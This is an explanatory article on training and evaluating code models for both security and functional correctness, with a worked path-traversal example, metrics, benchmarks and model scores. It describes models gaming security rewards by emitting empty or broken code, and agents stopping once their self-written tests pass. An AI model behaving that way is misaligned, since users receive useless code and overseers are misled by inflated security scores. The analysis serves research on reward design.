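# Balancing security rewards and functional correctness when training code models

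## What training for working and secure code involves

A code model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Users want these programs to do what the description asks, which is called functional correctness, and to have no vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Developers can train for both by having the model write many programs, scoring each one, and adjusting the model so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Tests of the program's behaviour determine the functional reward. A security checker, which is any tool that reports whether code is vulnerable, determines the security reward. A program can get a high score on either reward without getting one on the other, and a high security score is often much easier to get.

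### One task, four programs

Suppose a web service keeps its users' notes as files in the folder `/srv/notes`, some of them in subfolders. The model has to write a function, `read_note(name)`, that takes a file name typed by a user and returns the contents of that file. The obvious solution joins the folder and the name, and opens the result:

```python
import os
BASE = "/srv/notes"

def read_note(name):
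    with open(os.path.join(BASE, name)) as f:
        return f.read()
```

This works for `todo.txt`, but it also works for `../../etc/passwd`. Operating systems read `..` as "the parent folder", so that path leads out of `/srv/notes` to a system file listing the machine's user accounts. Typing `/etc/passwd` does the same thing, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the user's part begins with a slash. Security engineers call this weakness path traversal. We will call this code the open program.

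The guarded program adds four lines:

```python
def read_note(name):
    root = os.path.realpath(BASE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if not path.startswith(root + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("outside the notes folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

`realpath` finds the path's real location by resolving every `..` and following symbolic links (entries on the disk that point somewhere else). The function opens the file only if that location is inside the folder. `os.sep` adds a slash to the end of the folder's name. Without that slash, a neighbouring folder called `/srv/notes-private` would pass the check, because its path begins with the same characters.

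The empty program is shorter than either:

```python
def read_note(name):
    return ""
```

Nobody can steal the password file through this function, because it opens no file at all.

The last program is the botched one. Its only substantive line is `return open(BASE + name).read()`, which omits the slash between the folder and the file name. An ordinary request for `todo.txt` becomes `/srv/notestodo.txt`, which does not exist, so the function fails for honest users. An attacker who enters `/../../etc/passwd` supplies the missing slash and gets the contents of `/etc/passwd`.

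Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, label these outcomes with F for functional tests and S for security tests, each followed by a plus if the code passes all of those tests and a minus if it doesn't.

| Program | Request for `todo.txt` | Attacker's path | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | returns the note | refuses | F+S+ |
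| Open | returns the note | returns the password file | F+S− |
| Empty | returns nothing useful | returns nothing useful | F−S+ |
| Botched | fails | returns the password file | F−S− |

Only the guarded program is worth shipping, and the joint pass rate is the share of generated programs that land in its row.

### How to check a program

A unit test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected answer. For `read_note`, three reasonable tests would read `todo.txt`, `2026/march.txt` in a subfolder, and `draft.v2.txt`. The functional reward is usually the share of tests the program passes, as defined in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The guarded and the open program both score 3 out of 3.

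The MITRE Corporation maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered list of types of software weakness that gives the field a vocabulary for security mistakes. Path traversal is number 22, and MITRE's *CWE-22* divides it into relative traversal, which uses `..` (CWE-23), and absolute traversal, which uses a full path such as `/etc/passwd` (CWE-36). When a security checker reports a CWE number, it identifies a type of mistake but may not have established that anyone can exploit that particular instance.

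A static analyser searches source code for vulnerable patterns without running it. Many of its rules trace data from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. In the open program, `name` is the source and `open` is the sink, and the data passes directly from one to the other. The empty program has no sink, so the analyser has nothing to report.

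An attack test runs the program with hostile input and checks the result. For `read_note`, the test would supply `../../etc/passwd` and fail the program if it returned the contents of the password file. The empty program passes this test too.

Static analysers and attack tests can disagree about the same code. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* documents the path-traversal rule in CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. Its sample fix, labelled "GOOD", compares the user's path with `/server/static/images` but omits the final slash, so an attack test could retrieve a file from a neighbouring folder named `/server/static/images-old`. The Python fix in MITRE's entry includes the slash. Attack tests also have gaps, since each one tries only particular inputs. The botched program would pass a suite containing only `../../etc/passwd`, because without an extra slash at the front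 that path leads to a folder that does not exist. Some trainers use neither kind of tool and instead ask a trained model or a language-model judge to assess the code.

### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the model being trained, which papers call the policy. In each round, the trainer gives the model a prompt, such as the description of `read_note`. The model writes one or more programs, choosing each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated attempts differ. The trainer runs the unit tests and the security checker on every program and turns each program's results into a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, raising the probability of the tokens in programs that did better than expected and lowering it for those that did worse. The next round starts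 from the adjusted model.

A program does better than expected when its reward is above some baseline. The reward minus that baseline is called the advantage. Algorithms differ largely in where they get the baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot control and video games, learns the baseline. A value function, trained alongside the policy, predicts how much reward to expect, and the advantage measures how far the outcome beat the prediction. PPO also limits how much the model can gain from changing in a single update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

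min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update. For a bad token the incentive stops at 0.8.

In language models the value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), that drops the value function and samples a whole group of answers to the same prompt. The group's own average serves as the baseline. If the G answers earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

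A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Because an answer's score depends entirely on its peers, trainers often sample many more answers per prompt than they would with PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains.

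Suppose the four programs form one group, and the reward is 1 for passing all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. The guarded and open programs get 1, and the empty and botched ones get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the guarded and open programs each get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. With the security reward instead, the guarded and empty programs get +1 and the open and botched ones get −1. The guarded program is therefore reinforced no more strongly than the open program under the functional reward, or than the empty program under the security reward.

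Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move a model far from where it started. Trainers therefore often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and discourages the policy from assigning very different probabilities to the same tokens. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. In the PPO recipe that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the trainer subtracts β times the logarithm of the policy-to-reference probability ratio from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective. Some recent recipes, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty.

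The KL penalty matters for code because the reference model usually has some programming skill worth keeping. But the penalty can be too small to offset a reward for useless code. Suppose the reference model writes the empty program once in a thousand attempts, and the policy has drifted to writing it half the time. The ratio is 500, whose natural logarithm is about 6.2. With β at 0.04 and the penalty inside the reward, the empty program loses about a quarter of a point but gets a full point from the security checker. The penalty also measures only distance from the reference model, so it lowers the reward for an unfamiliar but correct guard in the same way as for an unfamiliar deletion.

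Another method, preference training, does not require scoring new programs as the model writes them. The trainer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO). For security, the natural pair is a vulnerable program and its repaired version, here the open program and the guarded one. The model can learn about functional correctness only from the pairs. If a security checker alone chose the preferred answers, it could prefer the empty program to the open one.

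### Why the two goals pull apart

The guarded program is both functional and secure, and most everyday programming tasks have some solution that is both. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes functionality and security as "two competing objectives" in training because of what each score requires.

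Code passes a unit test by producing the right output, and it passes a security check if the checker finds no vulnerability, such as a path from source to sink or a successful attack. A model can remove a vulnerability by deleting the risky operation, without understanding the task. As Wu and colleagues put it, "empty code would always be 'safe'". To pass the unit tests, the model has to solve the problem. Most security fixes add code rather than delete it, for example by adding a condition or an error handler.

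Reinforcement learning amplifies this difference because it can only reinforce what the model already produces. On a harder task, all eight programs in a group might fail every unit test, with seven vulnerable and one empty. The functional rewards are all 0, so no program scores above the group's average and the tests provide no training signal. The security rewards are 1 for the empty program and 0 for the rest. Their mean is 1/8 and their standard deviation is about 0.33, so the empty program gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. Adding the functional reward to the security reward would not change these advantages, because it is the same for all eight programs and cancels when the average is subtracted. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) describes the functional half of this problem as reward sparsity, where learning stalls because most programs receive no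 reward.

Sometimes there is no functional reward because nobody has written unit tests for the task. Wu and colleagues point out that comprehensive tests for a large and varied set of prompts often cost too much to be feasible. A security checker works on any program in a language it covers, without being set up for each task. A trainer with ten thousand prompts may well have a security verdict for all of them and unit tests for only a few.

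Like deletion, a genuine protection can break a program, typically by rejecting more than it needs to. GitHub's page recommends that file names ideally contain no more than one dot and no slashes. MITRE's entry gives similar advice, qualified by "if feasible". Applied to `read_note`, the rule stops every attack described above, but it also rejects `2026/march.txt` and `draft.v2.txt`, so the functional score drops from 3 out of 3 to 1 out of 3. The same rule would break nothing in a service that stores pictures in a single folder under names like `cat.jpg`. Whether a protection is too strict therefore depends on the task, and a security checker given only the code cannot determine this.

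Even the guarded program can be too strict on some readings of the task. If an administrator has placed a symbolic link in `/srv/notes` to a shared folder elsewhere on the disk, `realpath` resolves the link to a path outside `/srv/notes`, and the function rejects it. The task description does not specify whether users should be able to read those shared notes. The model could learn which behaviour its developers want only from a unit test for that case.

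Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* that input validation and error handling can make code more complex and occasionally introduce new failure points. In their worked example, a model hardens a function that unpacks an archive by making it raise an error whenever a file of the same name already exists. This prevents accidental overwriting but also makes the function fail the second time it is run on the same archive. A unit test that unpacks the archive only once would not detect the change.

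## Metrics and benchmarks that test both properties on the same program

An evaluator has to run unit tests and security checks on the same program, because separate pass rates don't show how often a model's code is both correct and secure. Suppose one model writes the guarded version of `read_note` half the time and the botched version the other half, while a second model alternates between the open version and the empty one. Each model passes the unit tests on 50% of attempts and the security checks on 50%, but half of the first model's programs are both correct and secure, while none of the second model's are.

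Most evaluators used to test security and functional correctness on different programs. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes the common practice of scoring security on a dataset of security-sensitive tasks, usually without unit tests, and functional correctness on a general programming dataset. Most of the general tasks are too simple to lead to vulnerabilities. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can therefore do well on both datasets even if it cannot write file-handling or database code that both works and is secure.

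### Counting successes in several attempts

The standard measure of functional correctness is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs written for the same task passes all the unit tests. To estimate it, the evaluator has the model write n programs per task, where n is at least k, and counts the c programs that pass:

pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of selections of k programs that contain no correct program. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

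The security metrics use the same formula with different counts. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces c with s, the number of secure programs, to get secure@k, and with sp, the number that are both correct and secure, to get secure-pass@k. Peng and colleagues' func-sec@k is the same quantity as secure-pass@k, and at k = 1 both are the joint pass rate. The empty program counts as a success under secure@k and as a failure under secure-pass@k.

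If 6 of a task's 10 samples are correct and 3 are both correct and secure, pass@1 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60 and secure-pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Pass@5 is 1.00, because only four programs are incorrect and any five must include a correct one. Secure-pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92, because 21 of the 252 ways to choose five programs use only the seven that are incorrect or insecure. The gap between the two metrics shrinks from 30 points at k = 1 to 8 at k = 5, although the programs are the same.

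On real benchmarks the gap closes more slowly, because for some tasks a model almost never writes a secure solution. Peng and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task from GPT-4o. From k = 1 to k = 50, its functional score rose from 80.8% to 93.5% and its joint score from 50.2% to 70.7%, narrowing the gap between them from about 31 points to 23.

A high score at large k is useful only if users can identify the program that is both correct and secure. Users with unit tests can find a working program among five, but to find a secure one they also need a reliable security checker. The choice of k can also reverse a result. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a comment about security to the prompts of CodeLlama-7B, a small code model, lowered its secure-pass@1 from 19.0% to 13.1% but raised its secure-pass@10 from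 38.9% to 51.0%. The comment therefore made programmers who accept the first suggestion less likely to get code that is both correct and secure.

### Security among the programs that work

Some evaluators instead measure how often a working program is also secure. They discard the programs that fail the functional tests and apply the formula to the rest. If n_p programs pass the functional tests and sp of those also pass the security checks, then

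secure@k_pass = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n_p − sp, k) / C(n_p, k) ]

At k = 1 this is sp/n_p, the conditional security rate. In the ten-sample example it is 3/6, or 50%. Its name is easy to confuse with secure@k, whose denominator also includes programs that do not work.

The conditional rate is useful to users who test every program and discard those that fail, because it measures what share of the programs they keep are secure. It doesn't measure how many they discard. Suppose a model writes 60 correct programs out of 100 before security training, 30 of them secure, and 20 correct programs out of 100 after training, 16 of them secure. The conditional rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the joint pass rate falls from 30% to 16%, so the model produces about half as many programs that are both correct and secure.

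The conditional rate can rise even as the joint pass rate falls. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied SafeCoder, an earlier method that fine-tunes models on secure and vulnerable code, to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The conditional rate rose from 76.5% to 82.3%, but pass@1 fell from 91.0% to 63.9% and the joint pass rate from 69.6% to 52.7%.

In these figures, the joint rate is the functional pass rate multiplied by the conditional rate. This holds when the evaluator pools all the programs, but it can fail when the evaluator averages task by task, as the formula specifies. If 5 of 10 correct programs are secure on one task and both of the 2 correct programs are secure on another, the average of the two rates is 75%, while pooling gives 7/12, or 58%. The formula is also undefined for a task with no correct programs, and an evaluator who skips such tasks measures security only on tasks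 the model can solve.

Older papers often report a weaker measure called SVEN-SR, named after the SVEN training method. Wendlinger and colleagues define it as the share of remaining programs that are secure after removing duplicates and programs that do not compile. It includes no functional test, so a file that contains only comments can count as secure.

### Partial credit

Under secure-pass, a secure program that fails one unit test out of twenty scores the same as the empty program. Dai and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since a developer may need only minimal effort to finish a program that mostly works. Their alternative, SAFE@k, gives secure programs credit for the share of unit tests they pass:

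SAFE@k = (1/k) · Σ secure_i · (e^(p_i) − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secure_i is 1 if the checker finds no vulnerability in program i and 0 otherwise, p_i is the share of unit tests that program i passes, and e is about 2.718. The exponential makes the last few tests a program passes count more than the first few.

The Effective Safety Rate (ESR) multiplies each task's functionality score by 1 if the program is secure and by 0 if it is not, then averages the results over tasks. Unlike SAFE, it does not use an exponential. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0 under secure-pass, about 0.38 under SAFE and 0.5 under ESR. The version of `read_note` that rejects every slash and every second dot passes one test in three, so it scores 0, 0.23 and 0.33, respectively. All three metrics give 1 to the guarded program and 0 to the open and empty ones.

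The k in SAFE@k means something different from the k in secure-pass@k. SAFE is an average over k programs, so drawing more programs does not push it towards 1. If the four incorrect programs in the ten-sample example pass no tests, SAFE@10 is 0.30, while secure-pass@10 is 1.00.

### What the benchmarks run

A joint metric requires tasks with both functional tests and a security check. Five benchmarks with such tasks differ in what the model must write and how the evaluator decides whether the result is secure.

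| Benchmark | Tasks | CWE types | Languages | What the model writes | Security checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | 91 | 34 | C/C++, Python | the rest of a partly written program | two static analysers |
| CWEval | 119 | 31 | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | a function with a given signature | tests on the running program |
| SusVibes | 186 | 77 | Python | changes to an existing project | a suite of security tests |
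| SecCodeBench-V2 | 98 | 22 | C/C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | one function inside a project | tests on the running program |
| DualGauge | 307 | 90 | C++, JavaScript, Python | a whole program from a description | a language model that reads a record of the run |

CodeGuard+ (2024) is a set of code-completion tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues reproduce one in which the prompt is the beginning of a web function that receives a stock order, followed by a comment saying that the next step is to insert the order into a database. The model can paste the user's text directly into the database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands, or pass the text separately through placeholders. Unit tests check whether the completed function works, and the analysers CodeQL and Sonar check for the weakness.

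Peng and colleagues built CWEval to test security by running each program instead of using a static analyser. For a task about checking web addresses, they show that CodeQL's rule catches two insecure solutions but misses two other insecure ones that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one. In CWEval's tests, a time limit exposes code that an attacker can stall with a difficult input, the memory checker AddressSanitizer reports out-of-bounds access in C, and a check on the stored data reveals whether an injected database command took effect.

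Every CWEval task also has at least two reference solutions, a secure one and an insecure one, which correspond to the guarded and the open program. The secure solution passes all the tests, so a perfect joint score is possible on each task. The insecure solution passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test, so the functional tests alone would let a vulnerable solution through. Peng and colleagues left security hints out of the task descriptions to imitate a user who isn't thinking about security. They also kept the functional side easy, so that a failure after security training would more likely reflect damage from the training than a hard task.

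*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes and SecCodeBench-V2 and uses both to evaluate FALCON, a system that attacks generated code and reports the successful attacks. SusVibes puts a coding agent, a model that can read files and run commands, inside a real software project. The agent edits the project, and separate functional and security suites then test the result. The average reference solution changes 172 lines, compared with 10 in CWEval. SecCodeBench-V2 also supplies the surrounding project, but the model writes or repairs only one function. Most of its tasks derive from real vulnerabilities, and there are versions with and without a security hint.

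Patir and colleagues rewrote the tasks of CodeGuard+ and two security-only datasets as plain descriptions without code, function names or a fixed language. A model can therefore answer the same description with a command-line tool or a web server. To run these varied programs, DualGauge uses an AI agent that writes a launch script and installs missing packages but is not allowed to repair the program. A language model, GPT-5 nano, then judges security from the code, the output and a trace of which statements ran.

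They chose a model as judge because a program's output doesn't always show a vulnerability. In their example, two programs given a hostile path both return nothing and exit normally. The trace shows that one rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed.

A model used as a judge makes errors. Patir and colleagues labelled 307 verdicts by hand, half of them on functional tests and half on security tests. About 9% of the judge's passes were wrong, and it failed about 12% of the cases that should have passed. It was least reliable on database and code injection, though there were only five or six examples of each. When the researchers simulated errors at these rates across the whole ranking, the top model almost never changed.

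### Scores of current models

On DualGauge, none of the ten models that Patir and colleagues prompted directly reached a joint pass rate of 15% in any language. The best was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, with 14.8% in Python, 8.4% in C++ and 8.0% in JavaScript. That limit does not extend to coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, reached 24.3% in Python. These are the Python results for the strongest models and the agents:

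| System | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (with thinking) | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |

Codex and OpenHands use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. OpenHands spent more than half its actions on steps suited to an existing project, such as listing folders, although the workspace was empty. Agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once those passed, so they left incomplete guards in the program if the guards passed those tests.

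Scores on CWEval and SecCodeBench-V2 are several times higher. Le and colleagues (October 2026) report results by language for models without security training or a repair loop. The table below averages their results across languages, weighted by the number of tasks in each, as inferred from the percentages. The same weighting reproduces the two overall scores they report for the smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

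| Model | CWEval, joint | SecCodeBench-V2, joint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April version) | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 57.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.7% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o, the best model in Peng and colleagues' original comparison, had a joint score of 50.2% on CWEval, so the best score has risen by about 20 points in two years. The table is already out of date, since GPT-5.6-luna, the newest OpenAI model that Le and colleagues tested, appears only in their SusVibes results.

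The SusVibes evaluation used three harnesses for each model. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks that passed the functional criterion, and the second is the share that passed the security criterion.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% / 17.7% | 93.0% / 28.5% | 59.1% / 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.2% / 16.1% | 81.7% / 22.0% | 67.7% / 18.8% |
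| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August version) | 87.1% / 25.3% | 91.9% / 19.4% | 66.7% / 17.7% |

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 scores highest on both properties, with 173 of the 186 tasks passing the functional criterion (93.01%) and 53 counted as secure (28.49%). Le and colleagues do not specify whether a task must also pass the functional criterion to count as secure, but only 13 tasks failed that criterion, so at least 40 of the 53 secure results also worked. The joint pass rate is therefore between 21.5% and 28.5%, and roughly seven in ten of the working solutions failed on security.

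DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on functional correctness in OpenCode than in SWE-agent, but lower on security. A developer who chose the harness by functional score would have chosen the less secure one for this model. SWE-agent stopped after 200 model calls or 30 minutes, while OpenCode had an hour and no limit on calls, which may explain part of the difference in functional scores.

### Why the levels differ so much

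Claude Opus 4.7 has a joint score of 72% on CWEval's Python tasks and 10.2% on DualGauge's. The model and language are the same, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and tests.

Part of the difference between CWEval and DualGauge results is functional. A CWEval prompt specifies the function's name, inputs and outputs, often with examples, whereas a DualGauge prompt leaves the model to guess them. Of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, 14 had the wrong form of output rather than a wrong computation. For instance, the program wrapped its answer in an extra layer of JSON or raised a different type of error from the one the test expected. Many developers would consider such a program nearly finished. The test environment explains a smaller part of the difference. Of 120 failed C++ programs that they reviewed, 22 failed only because a library was missing.

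Differences in functional correctness don't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks' joint rates. On DualGauge, 30% of the working Python programs from Opus 4.7 were also secure (10.2 of every 33.9). On CWEval, 72% of all programs were both working and secure, so at least 72% of the working ones must have been secure. DualGauge's security requirement is therefore much harder to meet, even when the program works.

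The reason is probably that each program must withstand many different attacks. Opus 4.7 passed 59.6% of DualGauge's individual security tests in Python, but passed all of a task's tests on only 24.0% of tasks. If a model passes each test with probability 0.73, and the tests are independent, it passes all of five tests only 21% of the time. Real tests are not independent, but the pattern is similar. Patir and colleagues found that in nine of ten failures to control hostile input, the program had a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden strings, that didn't cover the attack in the test. SusVibes shows the same pattern in larger programs. Averaged over the three harnesses, GPT-5.4 passed 77.6% of individual security tests but met the criterion on 20.3% of tasks, even though SusVibes allows a set number of failures per task.

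CodeGuard+ gives higher scores than CWEval for the same models. Wendlinger and colleagues ran an unmodified DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on both. The model had a functional score of 80.3% and a joint score of 52.8% on CodeGuard+, against 42.2% and 16.8% on CWEval. Because the functional score also fell by almost half, the change from static analysers to security tests cannot fully explain the gap.

A benchmark's mix of languages affects how models rank as well as how high they score. On SecCodeBench-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 62.2% to 53.6%, but more than half of the tasks are in Java, where Sonnet 4.6 scores 80.7% and GPT-5.4 scores 59.9%. If each language counted equally, GPT-5.4 would lead 52.5% to 50.7%. Go is hard for every model, and Opus 4.8 scores only 21% there on SecCodeBench-V2 and 26% on CWEval.

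Joint scores also depend on prompts and sampling. Peng and colleagues measured a joint score of 13.8% for CodeLlama-7B on CWEval, while Wendlinger and colleagues measured 19.0%. When Peng and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the joint score of Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, but that of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 39.6% to 36.9%.

The benchmarks are also small. CWEval has 119 tasks, so each is worth 0.84 percentage points. If those tasks are treated as a random sample of security-sensitive programming, a score of 62% has a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by 7.6 points on this benchmark.

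## Security gains that came from code that does not work

When evaluators ran unit tests and security checks on the same programs, they found that several methods had raised their security scores partly by breaking code. In the broadest comparison of this kind, Dai and colleagues applied four published methods for secure code generation to seven models and tested the outputs for security and correctness. Each method pushes a model towards code that a security checker accepts, as a security reward does. None of the four uses reinforcement learning, but a model trained on a security reward could fail in the same ways.

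SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model on vulnerable programs and their repaired versions. CodeGuard+, which shares its name with the benchmark described above, keeps the model's parameters fixed. It changes how the model picks each token, favouring tokens that lead to secure code, and adds security advice to the prompt. PromSec runs a loop outside the model. The static analyser Bandit checks a program, a separate neural network repairs the problems Bandit found, and the original model turns the repaired code into a new prompt for the next attempt. The loop stops when Bandit finds no problems. No unit test is involved in that decision, so an empty program would end the loop, as would a properly repaired one.

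### Scores before and after treatment

The comparison used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with an average of 5.6 unit tests each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 security-related tasks but came without unit tests, so Dai and colleagues had a language model write test inputs, ran the dataset's reference solutions on them, and recorded the results as the expected outputs. The extended version, SecCodePLT+, has about 7.5 tests per task. A program counted as secure only if none of three static analysers reported a vulnerability. All four methods ran on open models such as CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, except that PromSec could not run on StarCoder-1B, which only completes code. Only PromSec could run on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, because the other three methods need access to the model's internals.

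On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec mostly lowered both the joint pass rate and SAFE, a metric that gives partial credit. PromSec cut both by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. CodeGuard+ raised both scores on CodeLlama and Mistral-7B.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), the conference version of the study, adds significance tests. CodeGuard+'s changes on CodeLlama and Mistral are significant, but its slight declines on DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder are not (p = 0.95 and 0.86 for the joint pass rate). SafeCoder made no detectable difference on Qwen2.5-Coder either (p = 0.74).

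However, Dai and colleagues chose CodeGuard+'s security advice for each task by running the analysers on the untreated model's answer and looking up the weaknesses they reported. The advice therefore covered weaknesses already found in the model's answer to that task. A user would have to generate and scan a first version of the program to get the same advantage.

PromSec on the two commercial models is another case where the conditional security rate rises while the joint pass rate falls. These are the BigCodeBench scores, with the conditional rate calculated from the two rates above it:

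| | GPT-3.5, untreated | GPT-3.5, PromSec | GPT-4o, untreated | GPT-4o, PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all unit tests | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Joint pass rate | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| Conditional security rate | 63.4% | 77.3% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| SAFE | 0.4445 | 0.3810 | 0.4794 | 0.4765 |

The drop in SAFE for GPT-3.5 is 14%. Both versions of the study give it as 28%, which is a mistake.

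On GPT-3.5, PromSec reduced the number of working but vulnerable programs from 212 to 82, but it also reduced the number of working and secure programs from 367 to 279, which is a poor trade. The trade on GPT-4o is easier to defend. There, the number of working programs fell by 162, and vulnerable programs made up 138 of that net loss. Some users would gladly give up working code that is vulnerable, although they would also have 24 fewer programs that work and are secure.

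SecCodePLT+ is less informative because the models solve so few of its tasks. GPT-4o passed all the unit tests on only 105 tasks (8.7%). Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset. The way they built the tests may also contribute, since a reasonable program would fail if it formatted its output differently from the reference solution. At most three of the 21 changes in joint pass rate on this dataset were statistically significant.

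### What became of programs that had worked

Average scores don't show which programs changed. Dai and colleagues therefore took the tasks where the untreated model had written a working program and checked what the treated model wrote for them.

Two of the changes they counted produce a program that the analysers accept but the unit tests reject (F−S+). In one, the original program worked but was vulnerable, so the security score rises, as if the open version of `read_note` had turned into the empty one. In the other, the original program worked and was already secure, as if the guarded version had turned into the empty one, so the security score stays the same even though a good program has been lost.

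The first number in each cell below is the share of vulnerable working programs that became secure but stopped working. The second is the share of secure working programs that stayed secure but stopped working.

| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 18.8% / 69.0% | 22.8% / 73.0% | 11.9% / 33.6% | 12.9% / 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.6% / 33.9% | 1.0% / 20.6% | 1.0% / 16.8% | 35.8% / 77.1% |
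| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% / 59.5% | 13.7% / 28.4% | 21.2% / 39.6% | 43.2% / 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.3% / 72.5% | 13.9% / 84.1% | 0% / 8.7% | 30.6% / 62.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | – | – | 20.3% / 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 8.1% / 16.7% |

StarCoder-1B is missing from this table because it wrote so few working programs. Dai and colleagues highlight that CodeGuard+ broke 80% of StarCoder's vulnerable working programs, but the percentages in that row are consistent with a total of five programs, four of which broke.

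The second number is larger than the first in every cell, so the methods often broke programs that needed no repair. The two numbers are not quite comparable, though, because a vulnerable program that broke and stayed vulnerable appears in neither, which lowers the first number.

For BigCodeBench, Dai and colleagues report averages of 9.97% for the first kind of change and 42.04% for the second. The individual percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts, which give pooled averages of about 17% and 42%. The second reported average is therefore correct, but the first is too low by almost half. (A plain mean of the rows, which weights the handful of StarCoder programs the same as the hundreds from GPT-4o, would be 21% and 49%.) The conference version repeats the 9.97%. For SecCodePLT+, the reported averages of 11.75% and 35.04% agree closely with the pooled counts.

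A comparison that starts from working programs can only show losses. CodeGuard+ broke a third of the working, secure programs CodeLlama had produced, but still raised the joint pass rate because it produced more such programs on other tasks. PromSec's results for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of both losses and gains. Of the 430 programs that were working and secure at the start, at least 74 did not stay that way. PromSec finished with 406 such programs, so at least 50 were new. For GPT-3.5, at least 121 were lost and at least 33 gained. PromSec therefore lost more working, secure programs than it gained with both models. Some of these losses and gains may be due to chance, since a model that solves a task once can fail it on the next attempt.

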